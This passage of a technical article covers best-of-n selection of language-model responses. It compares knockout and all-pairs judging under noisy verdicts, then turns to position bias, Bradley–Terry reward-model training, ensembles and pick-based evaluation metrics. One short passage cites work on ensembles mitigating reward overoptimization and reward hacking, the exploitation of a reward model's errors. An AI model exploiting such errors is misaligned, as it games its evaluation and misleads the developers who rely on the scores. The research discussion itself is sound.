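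No method of counting the 120 all-pairs votes can match even the best-of-three knockout in this example. Suppose someone revealed which 11 responses were the worst. Votes involving those 11 would no longer help to order the top five, because each of the five beats each of the 11 with the same probability. The ten votes among the top five would remain, with 1,024 possible outcomes. Over all of these outcomes, choosing the response most likely to be the best is correct 63.5% of the time. No method can do better without the hint. The limit comes from having only one vote on each pair that matters, such as the best against the second-best.

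These gains depend on each repeated vote being a fresh, independent judgment, which is doubtful for language models.

### Why finding the best costs less than sorting

Even a perfect judge needs at least 45 comparisons to sort 16 responses, but only 15 to find the best. Noise makes the difference larger. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, proved how the number of comparisons must grow for N items if the chance of a wrong result is at most Q. Up to constant factors that depend on the judge's accuracy, the costs are

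- for finding the best item, N × log(1/Q)
- for sorting all the items, N × log(N/Q).

For a fixed Q, the number of judgments needed per item stays constant as N grows if we only want the best item, but grows with the logarithm of N if we want a full ranking.

A ranking is right only if all N − 1 pairs of neighbours are in the right order. As N grows, each verdict must be more reliable, so each pair needs more votes. Even if the judge were given the correct order of the 16 responses and only had to confirm it, with seven votes on each of the 15 neighbouring pairs, or 105 comparisons, all 15 majorities would be right only 60% of the time.

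The judge can find the best response without settling most of these pairs. If the ninth-best response knocks out the eighth-best, the final output is no worse. The only matches that matter are those of the best response, and in a knockout it plays only log₂ N of them. Nobody knows in advance which matches those are, but the later rounds have few matches, so repeating comparisons there adds little to the total. Feige and colleagues propose one comparison per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on, which always totals fewer than 3N. For 16 responses and an accuracy of 0.8, this takes 37 comparisons, and the best response wins with probability 65%.

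Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, worked out the constant as well. When the permitted error δ is small and p is the judge's accuracy, the best possible plan needs about

n × ln(1/δ) / ((2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)))

comparisons on average. They also give a lower bound that holds for any number of items. With 16 responses and p at 0.8, no plan can guarantee an error rate of 1% with fewer than 62 comparisons on average. Their method for large n first finds the best of a small random sample, then compares every other response with it, and runs a tournament only among those that seem better. Most of the responses drop out after a few votes against one strong opponent.

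Sorting by repeating every comparison about log n times takes on the order of n log² n comparisons, as *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains, and the method of Feige and colleagues reduces this to n log n. Accepting more mistakes can't bring the number below this order, because the lower bound in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) contains an n log n term that doesn't depend on the permitted error. A similar gap between finding the best item and ranking them all remains when accuracy differs between pairs and a nearly best item is good enough. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a knockout that uses a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items, while the ranking method by the same researchers needs an extra logarithmic factor.

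Judging every pair of responses, as in a round-robin league, takes many comparisons to identify the best one with near certainty. Ben-Naim and Hengartner estimate that the number of games a league needs before the best team almost surely has the most wins is proportional to N³, where N is the number of teams. Most of those games involve teams that have no chance of the title. A short preliminary round that eliminates the weaker teams reduces the total to about N^(9/5). In their simulations of this format, with the better team winning 75% of games, the best team won the title 70% of the time and one of the top three won it 98% of the time. Even with only ten teams, the format needed less than a tenth of the games of a full league.

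### When responses are simply good or bad

The comparison between plans changes under Conitzer and Sandholm's winner model. In this example, one response is correct, the other 15 are equally wrong, and the judge's accuracy is 0.8. A knockout still finds the correct response with probability 0.41, but comparing all pairs finds it about three quarters of the time. The wrong responses beat each other at random, so none of them is likely to reach 12 wins, the average for the correct response. In the earlier example, the second-best response beat nearly all the others.

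Several responses may also be correct. For this case, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that the response with the most pairwise wins is good, provided that at least one response is good and the judge is right on every pair of one good and one bad response. If there are B bad responses, each good response beats all of them and so has at least B wins. Each bad response loses to every good one and can beat at most the other B − 1 bad ones. The result holds even if verdicts between two good or two bad responses are random or cyclic.

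A knockout and a running champion also return a good response under this condition, because only another good response can eliminate a good one. But comparing all pairs can still return a good response when the judge makes some mistakes. If the judge makes no mistakes between good and bad, each good response beats all B bad ones and wins on average (G − 1)/2 of its comparisons with other good ones, for an average of B + (G − 1)/2 wins. A bad response can therefore reach the top only if at least G/2 of the good-versus-bad verdicts are wrong. With five good responses among 16, any two wrong verdicts are harmless, whereas a knockout can output a bad response after one wrong verdict in the final.

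Hanneke and colleagues use this result to show when a system can learn to select good responses from labelled examples. Their guarantee requires a very accurate judge. If each response has a 20% chance of being good and the system may fail on 10% of prompts, their formula gives 15 responses, which make 105 pairs. For the guarantee to hold across all 105, the judge may misjudge a good-versus-bad pair only about once in every 2,100 randomly drawn pairs. This accuracy is sufficient for the proof, but we can infer little from it about how well comparing all pairs works with a weaker judge.

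Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, give a more practical calculation for knockouts. If a share f of the responses entering a round is correct, and the judge is right with probability p when a correct response meets an incorrect one, the share after the round is at least

f + (2p − 1) × f × (1 − f).

If 30% of the responses are correct at the start and p is 0.8, four rounds raise that share to 43%, 57%, 72% and 84%. A knockout among 16 responses thus outputs a correct one 84% of the time, although it would find a single best response only 41% of the time. Eliminating a correct response early matters less when other correct responses remain.

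### Experiments with language models

Chen and colleagues tested both plans on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with four votes per match. They used the open models Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B together to write and judge the answers. A knockout raised accuracy from 45% to 55% with 64 candidates, and all pairs raised it to 53% with 16. When they gave both plans the same candidates, the differences were small and neither plan was consistently better. Comparing each of 16 candidates with only four or five opponents gave almost the same accuracy as comparing it with all 15, so many of the comparisons in the all-pairs plan may be unnecessary.

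In November 2026, Guan and Du compared selecting a solution by knockout, by score, and by voting on answers. GPT-5.2 wrote eight solutions to each problem, and five verifiers using a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decided each match. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method selected a correct solution.

| selection from 8 solutions | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | chess validity |
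|---|---|---|---|---|
| most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| top score from a reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| most approvals from the five verifiers | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| knockout | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many fields, and the chess task asks for a legal destination square for a piece. The reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so its lower results may be due as much to a weaker judge as to the use of scores. The fairest comparison is with approvals, where the same verifiers accepted or rejected one solution at a time. Comparing pairs was better on all four tasks, but the difference on HMMT was within the margin of error, and the knockout can use up to four times as much input text. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, there was less to gain. On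 AIME, the knockout reached 98.0% and the reward model 97.3%.

For the 300 chess problems, Guan and Du also had the verifiers judge all 28 pairs of GPT-5.2's solutions. Picking the solution that won the most matches gave 75.7% correct, compared with 70% for the knockout. At least one of the eight solutions was correct in 80% of the problems, so no method could exceed 80%. Judging all pairs therefore recovered more than half of the ten points that the knockout had missed, but took four times as many matches. Guan and Du nonetheless conclude that a knockout captures most of the available signal. Five random draws of the knockout gave between 68.7% and 71.3%, so luck in the draw doesn't explain the gap. The result fits the calculation for good and bad responses, where judging all pairs is more likely to pick a good response despite a wrong verdict, but it covers only one task and one pair of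 models.

Other work also favours comparing solutions over scoring them individually. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) selects solutions with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairwise verdicts. In its test on 500 pairs, the judge was right 86% of the time when it saw both solutions together, but 59% when it judged them separately, because it too often accepted wrong solutions. Singh and colleagues found that selection by pairwise comparison raised accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% for a single solution to 63.9%. Guan and Du cite earlier work on PairJudge RM, a reward model trained to compare two mathematical solutions and used in a knockout tournament.

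### Cyclic verdicts

When a judge's verdicts on three responses form a cycle, a knockout returns whichever response sits out the first match, while comparing all pairs gives a three-way tie. If the judge errs independently on each pair and has accuracy p, the probability of a cycle is p(1 − p). This is 16% when p = 0.8 and 25% when the judge guesses at random.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's verdicts are inconsistent when it compares three models' responses to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three models were similar in strength. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to what random verdicts would produce. Both judges are now old, but in Guan and Du's more recent experiments, 2% to 11% of triples were still inconsistent, depending on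 the verifier.

A low rate of cycles doesn't show that a judge is accurate. If all the responses differ in length, a judge that always prefers the longer one never produces a cycle, but it may often be wrong. In Guan and Du's tests, the majority verdict of the GPT-5-mini verifiers was right in 78% to 88% of matches between a correct and an incorrect solution. Independent errors at that rate would produce cycles in about 11% to 17% of triples, and matches between equally good solutions would add more. The individual verifiers were inconsistent in only 4% to 11% of triples. Some cycles may have been hidden because the verifiers could declare no preference, but the low rate also suggests that many of their errors followed a consistent pattern.

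Consistent errors are harder to handle because they look like a real ranking by quality. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing all pairs can tolerate some of them, because a correct solution can lose every match to one wrong solution and still have the highest overall win rate. But neither plan is safe against a wrong solution that the judge prefers in nearly every match.

### Position bias

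The order in which language-model judges see two responses also affects which one they choose. When Guan and Du's verifiers compared GPT-5.2's solutions, they chose the one shown first 32% to 36% of the time. When they compared Qwen3-8B's solutions on HMMT, they chose the first one 68% of the time.

A running champion is especially sensitive to position bias if the champion always appears in the same place. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when the better response comes second and 70% when it comes first, which still averages 80%. If the champion always comes first, the best of 16 responses wins only 19% of the time, down from 24%. If the champion always comes second, the best response wins 36% of the time. A bias towards the champion helps here because a response that has won several matches is more likely to be good.

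Guan and Du have the judge compare each pair in both orders and pick the winner at random when the two verdicts disagree. This removes any advantage a response gets from its position, but doubles the number of calls to the judge. Xu and colleagues also averaged over both orders and still found cycles. They conclude that position bias is a major cause of inconsistent verdicts, but not the only one.

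### Repeated calls that share an error

A judge that rereads the same two responses will repeat some of its mistakes. Suppose the judge is always wrong about 10% of pairs and right 8/9 of the time on the rest, so its average accuracy is still 0.8. With three votes per match, the best of 16 responses wins 57% of the time instead of 64%. Even with unlimited votes, that response's chance of winning can't exceed 0.9^4, or 66%.

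Guan and Du's experiments suggest that the problem is serious. In one version of their knockout, a judge decided each match by answering a single general question about which solution was better. In another, the same judge answered that question five times and the majority decided. Five independent votes would raise an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.94. But across two writers and the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the repeated votes raised the final result by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing them with five verifiers that each checked a different aspect helped much more. With GPT-5.2 on AIME, the result went from 69.3% to 82.7%. Guan and Du don't report how accurate each verifier was alone, so part of this gain may come from better instructions.

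If asking the judge about the same pair again brings new information, a knockout with repeated votes finds the best response with the fewest judge calls. If the judge mostly gives the same answer each time, extra calls are better used on new opponents or a different judge. An inexpensive way to find out is to ask the judge several times about a few hundred pairs with known answers and check whether the majority vote is clearly more accurate than a single vote.

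### A test that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have directly tested, on language-model responses, whether the most likely winner is better than the top response in the most likely ranking. Guan and Du came closest. They collected verdicts on all 28 pairs for each of 300 chess problems, but reported only the count of wins. These problems also have no true order of quality to recover, because a legal move is either right or wrong.

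Their other chess task, finding the best move in a position, would suit the test better because a chess engine grades each answer, which gives a nearly complete order. An experimenter could collect eight different moves for each position and one verdict on every pair, then measure the judge's accuracy on separate positions. With eight responses, both estimates are quick to compute exactly. The experiment should include the win count as a third method, since it may beat both if the judge is more accurate on pairs that are further apart.

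Only positions where the two methods pick different moves can distinguish them, so the test has to be large. Suppose exactly one of the two estimates finds the best move in 5% of positions, and the most likely winner is the correct estimate in 60% of those. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 3,900 positions. Three hundred positions would include only about 15 where exactly one estimate is correct.

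## Training a reward model that will only be used to pick

Unlike a pairwise judge, a reward model does most of its comparing during training, before the prompt arrives. Its scores are used for best-of-n selection and for training other language models by reinforcement learning, and these two uses depend on different properties of the scores.

### What a pick needs from the scores

Best-of-n selection depends only on which response to a prompt has the highest score. If a reward model gives three responses the scores 3, 2 and 0, best-of-n would select the same response if the scores were 103, 102 and 100, or 3, −1 and 2.9. Partly for this reason, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures a reward model's error by the pairs of responses it puts in the wrong order. Multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error without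 affecting the selection.

Reinforcement learning uses more of the information in the scores than picking does. Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual method ideally multiplies the original probability of each response y by e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is its score and β sets the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β at 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, and a three-point lead multiplies them by 20. The order of the lower-scoring responses also matters, because the trained model will still write some of them.

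Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves this optimum unchanged, because the constant cancels in the rescaling (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Pointwise or Pairwise*). Such constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large collection of responses as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained several reward models for this purpose in *Poolwise*. The model with the highest accuracy within prompts selected a lower-rated set than one also trained to match each prompt's average rating.

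The order of the losers still matters in training, because nobody knows then which responses will compete, and a response that loses in one set may be the best in another. But some distinctions decide far more picks than others. A response at the generating model's median is the best of 16 in only about one in 33,000 of the sets that include it. The best of 16 comes from the model's top tenth 81% of the time, yet only 1% of randomly drawn pairs have both responses in that tenth. Random pairs therefore include few direct examples of the comparisons that usually decide a pick.

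Reward models can be weak at telling correct responses from incorrect ones among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes scores for 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem–model pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. The reward model then scores the correct response higher in 71% of correct–incorrect pairs. But if both kinds are equally common, a response with a score of 4 is 1.7 times as likely to be incorrect as correct.

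Examples of high-quality responses can help a reward model tell good responses apart. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports an experiment with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring the responses to a prompt. Among high-quality responses, the initial rubrics agreed with a reference judge on only 40.3% of preferences. Refining them with one pair of good responses raised agreement to 42.2%, and using four pairs of excellent responses raised it to 49.2%. Among low-quality responses, agreement started at 66.2%, and the four excellent pairs raised it to 68.9%.

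### What Bradley–Terry training delivers

Consider one prompt and a pool of possible responses, with both members of each training pair drawn at random from the pool. Let P(y, z) be the share of judgments that prefer y to z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose score is higher by t wins with probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, if there are unlimited votes and training can set each response's score freely, the scores rank responses by their average win rate against the pool.

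Training minimises a loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to each recorded choice. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)],

which is the predicted win rate of y minus its actual win rate. At the optimum this is zero for every response, so the predicted and actual win rates are equal. The predicted rate is f(r(y)), where

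f(t) = average over z of σ(t − r(z)).

This function is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. The proof requires a finite optimum, which doesn't exist if, for example, one response wins every vote.

The average win rate is the Borda score divided by the number of comparisons, so training produces the Borda order for the pool, even if Bradley–Terry is not the true noise model. Every pool gives the same order if Bradley–Terry is true, but otherwise the order can depend on which other responses were in the pool, as in a table of Young's with 100 voters and six options.

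| | over a | over b | over c | over d, e and f combined | win count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 51 | 54 | 180 | 285 |
| b | 49 | – | 68 | 166 | 283 |
| c | 46 | 32 | – | 211 | 289 |
| d | 42 | 44 | 30 | 105 | 221 |
| e | 40 | 48 | 34 | 93 | 215 |
| f | 38 | 42 | 25 | 102 | 207 |

Among a, b and c alone, b is the Borda winner with 117 votes, against 105 for a and 78 for c. Options d, e and f each lose to all three by a majority, but adding them gives c the highest win count, because c beats them by the largest margins. Option a, however, beats every other option by a majority.

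Suppose these six responses are in the training pool, and the candidates at selection time are only a, b and c. The reward model picks c, which loses to both a and b. Its fitted scores imply that judges would prefer c to b about 51% of the time, but they did so only 32% of the time. With 100 votes, an error of 19 points is nearly four standard deviations, so Bradley–Terry is clearly wrong about this pair. Under the ranking model with p at 0.6, a has a 68% probability of being the best of the three, b has 32%, and c has almost none. The ranking model doesn't fit the table well either, but picking c is hard to defend.

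The reward model's scores depend on how often each response appears in the pool, as well as on which responses are in it. In Condorcet's table with 60 voters, c beats b by 31 to 29, but b does better than c against a. If the training pairs include a often, b gets the higher score. If a comparison between identical responses counts as a tie, b's average win rate is higher than c's exactly when a makes up more than one seventh of the pool. Halpern and colleagues stress that generated pools often contain many paraphrases of the same answer. A generator that rewords a more often could therefore change whether the reward model scores b or c higher, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

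One remedy is to take the training pairs from the generator that will write the candidates and include more of its strong responses, because those compete for the top place. Another is to use the reward model only to make a shortlist, then have a judge compare the shortlisted responses directly. With a, b and c on the shortlist, either a majority of direct votes or a count of wins would rule out c.

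Replacing each pair's votes with the majority verdict also changes the order. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then ranks responses by how many majorities they win, which is the Copeland rule. In Young's table this puts a first, with five wins out of five, and a would stay first in any pool. But the method requires several votes per pair, and most preference data have only one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats standard reward training's tendency to miss a Condorcet winner as a failing inherited from Borda.

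Real training is far from the conditions of the proof. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response in reward modelling typically appears in just one comparison, whereas public arenas that rank language models had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. One comparison is too little data to estimate a useful separate score for each response, so a neural network predicts scores from features of the text, and a vote on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses to other prompts. With unlimited votes and a sufficiently flexible network, the resulting ranking would approach the Borda order.

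### One fitted reward function or many

When there are few votes, many reward functions fit them almost equally well, but these functions may give the highest score to different responses to a new prompt. Training normally returns one of them. Picking the response that the best-fitting function scores highest is similar to picking the top response in the most likely ranking, since both methods use a single complete hypothesis and ignore the rest.

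Suppose only three reward functions are plausible, with posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first scores A highest, and the other two score B highest. The most probable function therefore picks A, but B is the best response with probability 0.6. To find the response most likely to be best, we add up the probabilities of the functions that score each response highest and choose the response with the largest total, as with rankings. An earlier section showed that the two methods agree for Bradley–Terry with a free score for each response and equal numbers of votes. Reward models meet neither condition, so the methods may disagree.

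In practice, developers approximate the set of plausible functions with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The system can pick the response that the most models score highest, or the one with the highest average score. The share of models that score a response highest estimates its chance of being best. Averaging is closer to maximising expected quality, provided the scores measure quality on a common scale.

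Members of an ensemble need comparable score gaps before their scores are averaged. Suppose the first of the three functions, with weight 0.4, scores A one point above B, while the other two, with a combined weight of 0.6, score B one point above A. The weighted average then favours B by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If someone doubles all the scores of the first function, it still ranks A first, but the average now favours A by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Adding a constant to all of a function's scores for a prompt doesn't cause this problem, because it raises the average of every response equally.

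Recent systems mostly combine scores. *PRISM* (2026), a system for improving the code that describes computer chips, trains several reward models with different random seeds and ranks candidate designs by

average score + β × variance of the scores.

The variance term favours designs on which the reward models disagree. As with the shortlists discussed earlier, an uncertain design can be worth including, because *PRISM* only selects a few designs for a synthesis tool, which then measures each one's power use, speed and area. The same rule would be strange for a final pick.

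*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a model that scores partial solutions with 20 small networks attached to one large vision-language model. Another network estimates how much weight to give each score. The system adds a different random function to each small network's output so that they don't all learn the same reward function. It again takes a weighted average of the scores rather than counting how many networks favour each solution.

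When the pick is final, it may be safer to make the opposite adjustment and mark down responses whose scores are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a theoretical case for this pessimistic selection. Pessimism is meant to help because the highest-scoring of many responses is often one that the reward model has overrated. The average score under a correct posterior distribution would already allow for this, but the average of a few similar networks may not. Pessimism also moves the choice further from the response most likely to be best, which may have an uncertain score.

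*Whether or Where?* (2026) cites two earlier papers on using ensembles against such overrating. According to their titles, ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization" and "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which is the exploitation of a reward model's errors. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same votes. Nobody seems to have tested on language-model outputs whether counting favourites picks better responses than averaging scores, so the example with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is an argument for trying it, not a measured gain.

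### Pairs, first choices and correct order

A developer who only wants good picks might collect different votes, or train on the same votes with a different loss. If a judge sees K responses and names the best, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry, called the Plackett–Luce model, gives the probability of choosing response i as

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K)).

A full ranking is then a series of such choices: the best of all K responses, the best of those remaining, and so on. Training on first choices alone keeps only the first factor of the ranking's likelihood and discards the order of the other responses.

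*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses two ways of learning from complete rankings. One maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of each ranking, and the other splits each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as independent Bradley–Terry comparisons. Both methods converge on the true scores if the model is right, but the first gives more precise estimates from a large data set. Splitting is approximate because the pairs from one ranking aren't independent. With three equally good responses, for example, each has a 1/3 chance of being ranked first, but multiplying its two pairwise probabilities gives 1/4.

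Later results are mixed. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), one group found that splitting rankings into pairs was faster and worked better in practice than the Plackett–Luce likelihood, while another proved that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to small changes when preferences are nearly unanimous. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) reports that splitting rankings into all pairs gave the worst results of the methods it compared and took much longer to train. That experiment trained language models directly on preferences, without a reward model, so it is weak evidence about reward models used only to pick responses.

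The losses also differ less than their names suggest. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 2 and its three rivals have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a first-choice loss, 87% of the downward pressure on the rivals' scores falls on the strongest one, compared with 78% if the chosen response is paired with each rival separately. Both losses concentrate on the rival most likely to cause a wrong pick. Adding pairs of losers to the training makes a larger difference. These pairs can teach the network features that matter for other prompts, but can also force it to learn an order where none exists.

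Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, measured the effect on actual picks. They trained a reward model with each of three losses on the same mathematics solutions, written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The reward model has about two million parameters and takes Qwen3-1.7B's internal states as input. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the highest-scoring of eight solutions was correct, with the standard deviation over training runs.

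| training loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution | 85.9 ± 0.6 | 66.9 ± 0.9 |
| complete ranking (ListMLE) | 84.6 ± 1.4 | 66.7 ± 1.4 |
| each solution judged separately | 83.9 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 2.2 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pairwise loss clearly beat separate judgments and beat the complete-ranking loss by about one standard deviation. On the harder MATH-500, the differences were well within the variation between runs. Li and Zhu think the ranking loss suffers because it forces an order on solutions that are all correct. The pairwise loss doesn't impose that order, but it isn't a first-choice loss either, since it uses every correct and incorrect solution.

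Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for choosing good responses doesn't need Bradley–Terry, because it only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether the judge chose or rejected it. When training draws pairs evenly from one pool, the probability that a response was chosen is its average win rate, so with unlimited data the classifier produces the same Borda order as Bradley–Terry.

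The two methods can differ when responses face opponents of different strength. In the earlier example, where A owed most of its wins to a weak opponent that B never faced, the classifier would rank A higher and Bradley–Terry would rank B higher. Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and several levels of noise in the votes, and concluded that classification is an effective and more flexible alternative. But they aim to order the responses correctly, while a pick requires only the best one, so the classification loss doesn't concentrate on the top place either.

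Lee and colleagues asked whether a model trained on numerical ratings should learn the ratings themselves or only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Some prompts have high ratings for every response, and a model that learns absolute ratings must account for that shared level even though it can't affect a pick. Taking differences removes it. But differences carry little information when nearly all the responses to a prompt are equally good, and in a simulation of that case, learning absolute ratings gave lower regret.

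They then tested simple scoring models on responses by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 1,000 prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models as a stand-in for true quality. With 512 rated responses per training prompt, learning differences reduced the regret of the top-scored response by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%, depending on which reward model supplied the ratings. The advantage was statistically clear for all three reward models with 64 or more responses per prompt. Many preference data sets have only two responses per prompt, and the experiment does not establish a clear advantage in that case.

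The most direct way to train for picking is to reward only the correct first choice. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) did this with language models that read two to five programs together and name the best. Exactly one program in each set passed all its tests. In the main version of training, the model received a reward of 1 for naming that program and 0 otherwise, which worked better than the other reward schemes they tried.

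One study measured top choices and full rankings separately. Learning from wrong attempts as well as right ones improved top choices by about the same amount at every model size, but it improved rankings more as the models grew. On the hardest comparisons, the most efficient training method for top choices at 14 billion parameters was not the most efficient one for rankings. These models name a winner instead of scoring each response, so the result may not apply to ordinary reward models. But it shows that a developer who needs only the top choice can pick the wrong training method by testing full rankings.

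The experiments support training on comparisons within a prompt more than they support any special loss for the top-ranked response. Nobody seems to have run a direct test yet, which would involve training the same reward model on the same sets of K responses, once with first choices and once with all pairs, and comparing the regret of the two models' picks.

The selection of training pairs may matter as much as the loss. Developers often generate N responses, mark the best as chosen, and mark either a random other response or the worst as rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which scores Bradley–Terry training then aims for. Let F be the share of the generator's responses that are worse than a given response. When the rejected response comes from a separate draw and there are very many possible responses, their formulas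 reduce to

- (N − 1) × ln F, if the rejected response is random
- (N − 1) × ln(F/(1 − F)), if it is the worst of N.

Both target scores increase with F, so both rank responses correctly, but they space them very differently. When N is 8 and the rejected responses are random, the target score at the 99th percentile is only 0.7 above the score at the 90th, while the score at the median is 11 above the score at the 10th. The scores of strong responses are then so close that a small error in the learned scores can reverse their order. When the rejected response is the worst of eight, the first gap is 17 and the second is 15.

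A drawback of a larger N is that the data contain mostly extreme pairs and few comparisons between middling responses. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, Pukdee and colleagues found that 2,048 pairs with N at 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N at 2, but required twice as many generated responses. They recommend a large N when votes are expensive and a small one when generating responses is the main cost. Rejecting the worst response worked better than rejecting a random one when pairs were few, and about equally well when they were plentiful. All these results are pairwise accuracies, so the advantage of wider spacing at the top for picking remains theoretical.

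*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) measured how well reward models pick the best response from a set of eight. Models trained on pairs chosen for labelling by the paper's method picked better responses than models trained on pairs chosen by five other methods. The test used 1,000 prompts kept out of training, and two other reward models scored the picks.

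## Testing a reward model by its picks and choosing n

Many of the training results in the previous section are reported as pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model orders correctly. Developers often compare reward models by this figure, but a model with high pairwise accuracy can still pick bad responses.

Suppose each prompt has four responses, which form six pairs. A reward model that swaps only the best two orders five of the six pairs correctly, or 83%, but always picks the second-best response. A model that puts the best response first and reverses the other three always picks the best response, even though it orders only three pairs correctly, or 50%. With 16 responses there are 120 pairs, and swapping the top two leaves 119 of them right. A model that reverses all but the best response can still pick the best one every time while ordering only 15 pairs correctly,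 or 12.5%.

### Measuring the picks

Top-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which the selected response is truly the best one. Regret, as before, is the average gap in quality between the best available response and the selected one. A third measure, recovery, is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the selector achieves:

recovery = (average quality of picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of best responses − average quality of random picks).

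A random selector has a recovery of 0% and a perfect one has 100%. Landesberg gives an example of four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A reward model that swaps the top two has a regret of 0.20. A random pick would average 0.7425, so recovery is −27%. The model orders 83% of the pairs correctly and still does worse than chance. If the qualities were 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.40, the same swap would give a regret of only 0.01 and a recovery of 96%. Top-choice accuracy is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish a small loss of quality from a large one.

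To measure these quantities, a developer needs prompts that were not used to train or tune the selector. The model that will write the candidates in practice should generate M responses to each prompt, where M is several times the largest n being considered. The developer then determines the true quality of each response with an answer key, a test suite or careful raters, and scores every response with the selector.

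There is no need to draw random sets of n responses, because the average over every possible set has an exact formula. Sort the M responses to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest. The response in place j wins only in sets where the other n − 1 members come from the j − 1 places below it. Its chance of being picked is therefore

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the top-scored response has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3, the third 1/6 and the last 0. Multiplying each weight by the response's true quality and adding up gives the expected quality of the pick. Sorting by true quality instead gives the expected quality of the best available response, and the difference is the regret. The same M responses serve for every n up to M, although the estimate is less reliable when n is close to M because the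 sets then overlap heavily.

If the system breaks ties at random, the developer should replace each tied response's true quality with the average for its tied group before applying the weights. Breaking ties by position in the file can give a misleading result if, for example, the correct answers come first. The formula doesn't apply to a judge that runs a knockout, so the developer has to simulate the knockout on random sets.

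Errors in the quality ratings make the selector's regret look too large. The response with the highest rating is often one that the raters overrated, so the measured quality of the best response is too high. If each response has two independent ratings, using the first to identify the best response and the second to measure its quality removes this overestimate. The measured quality can then be slightly too low, because the first rating sometimes identifies the wrong response.

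Margins of error should come from resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg does, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence. Recovery should be calculated as a ratio of averages over all prompts, because calculating it for each prompt would mean dividing by zero whenever all the responses to a prompt are equally good.

### A judge with a decent correlation and poor picks

Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Each prompt had four comparable responses: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The data included a reference score for every response. Landesberg treated this score as the response's true quality but acknowledged that it is only a proxy. GPT-5 rated the responses one at a time, from 0 to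 100.

Picking responses by GPT-5's ratings gave a recovery of only 21.0% and a top-choice accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 25% for a random pick. Over all the responses, the ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider good enough.

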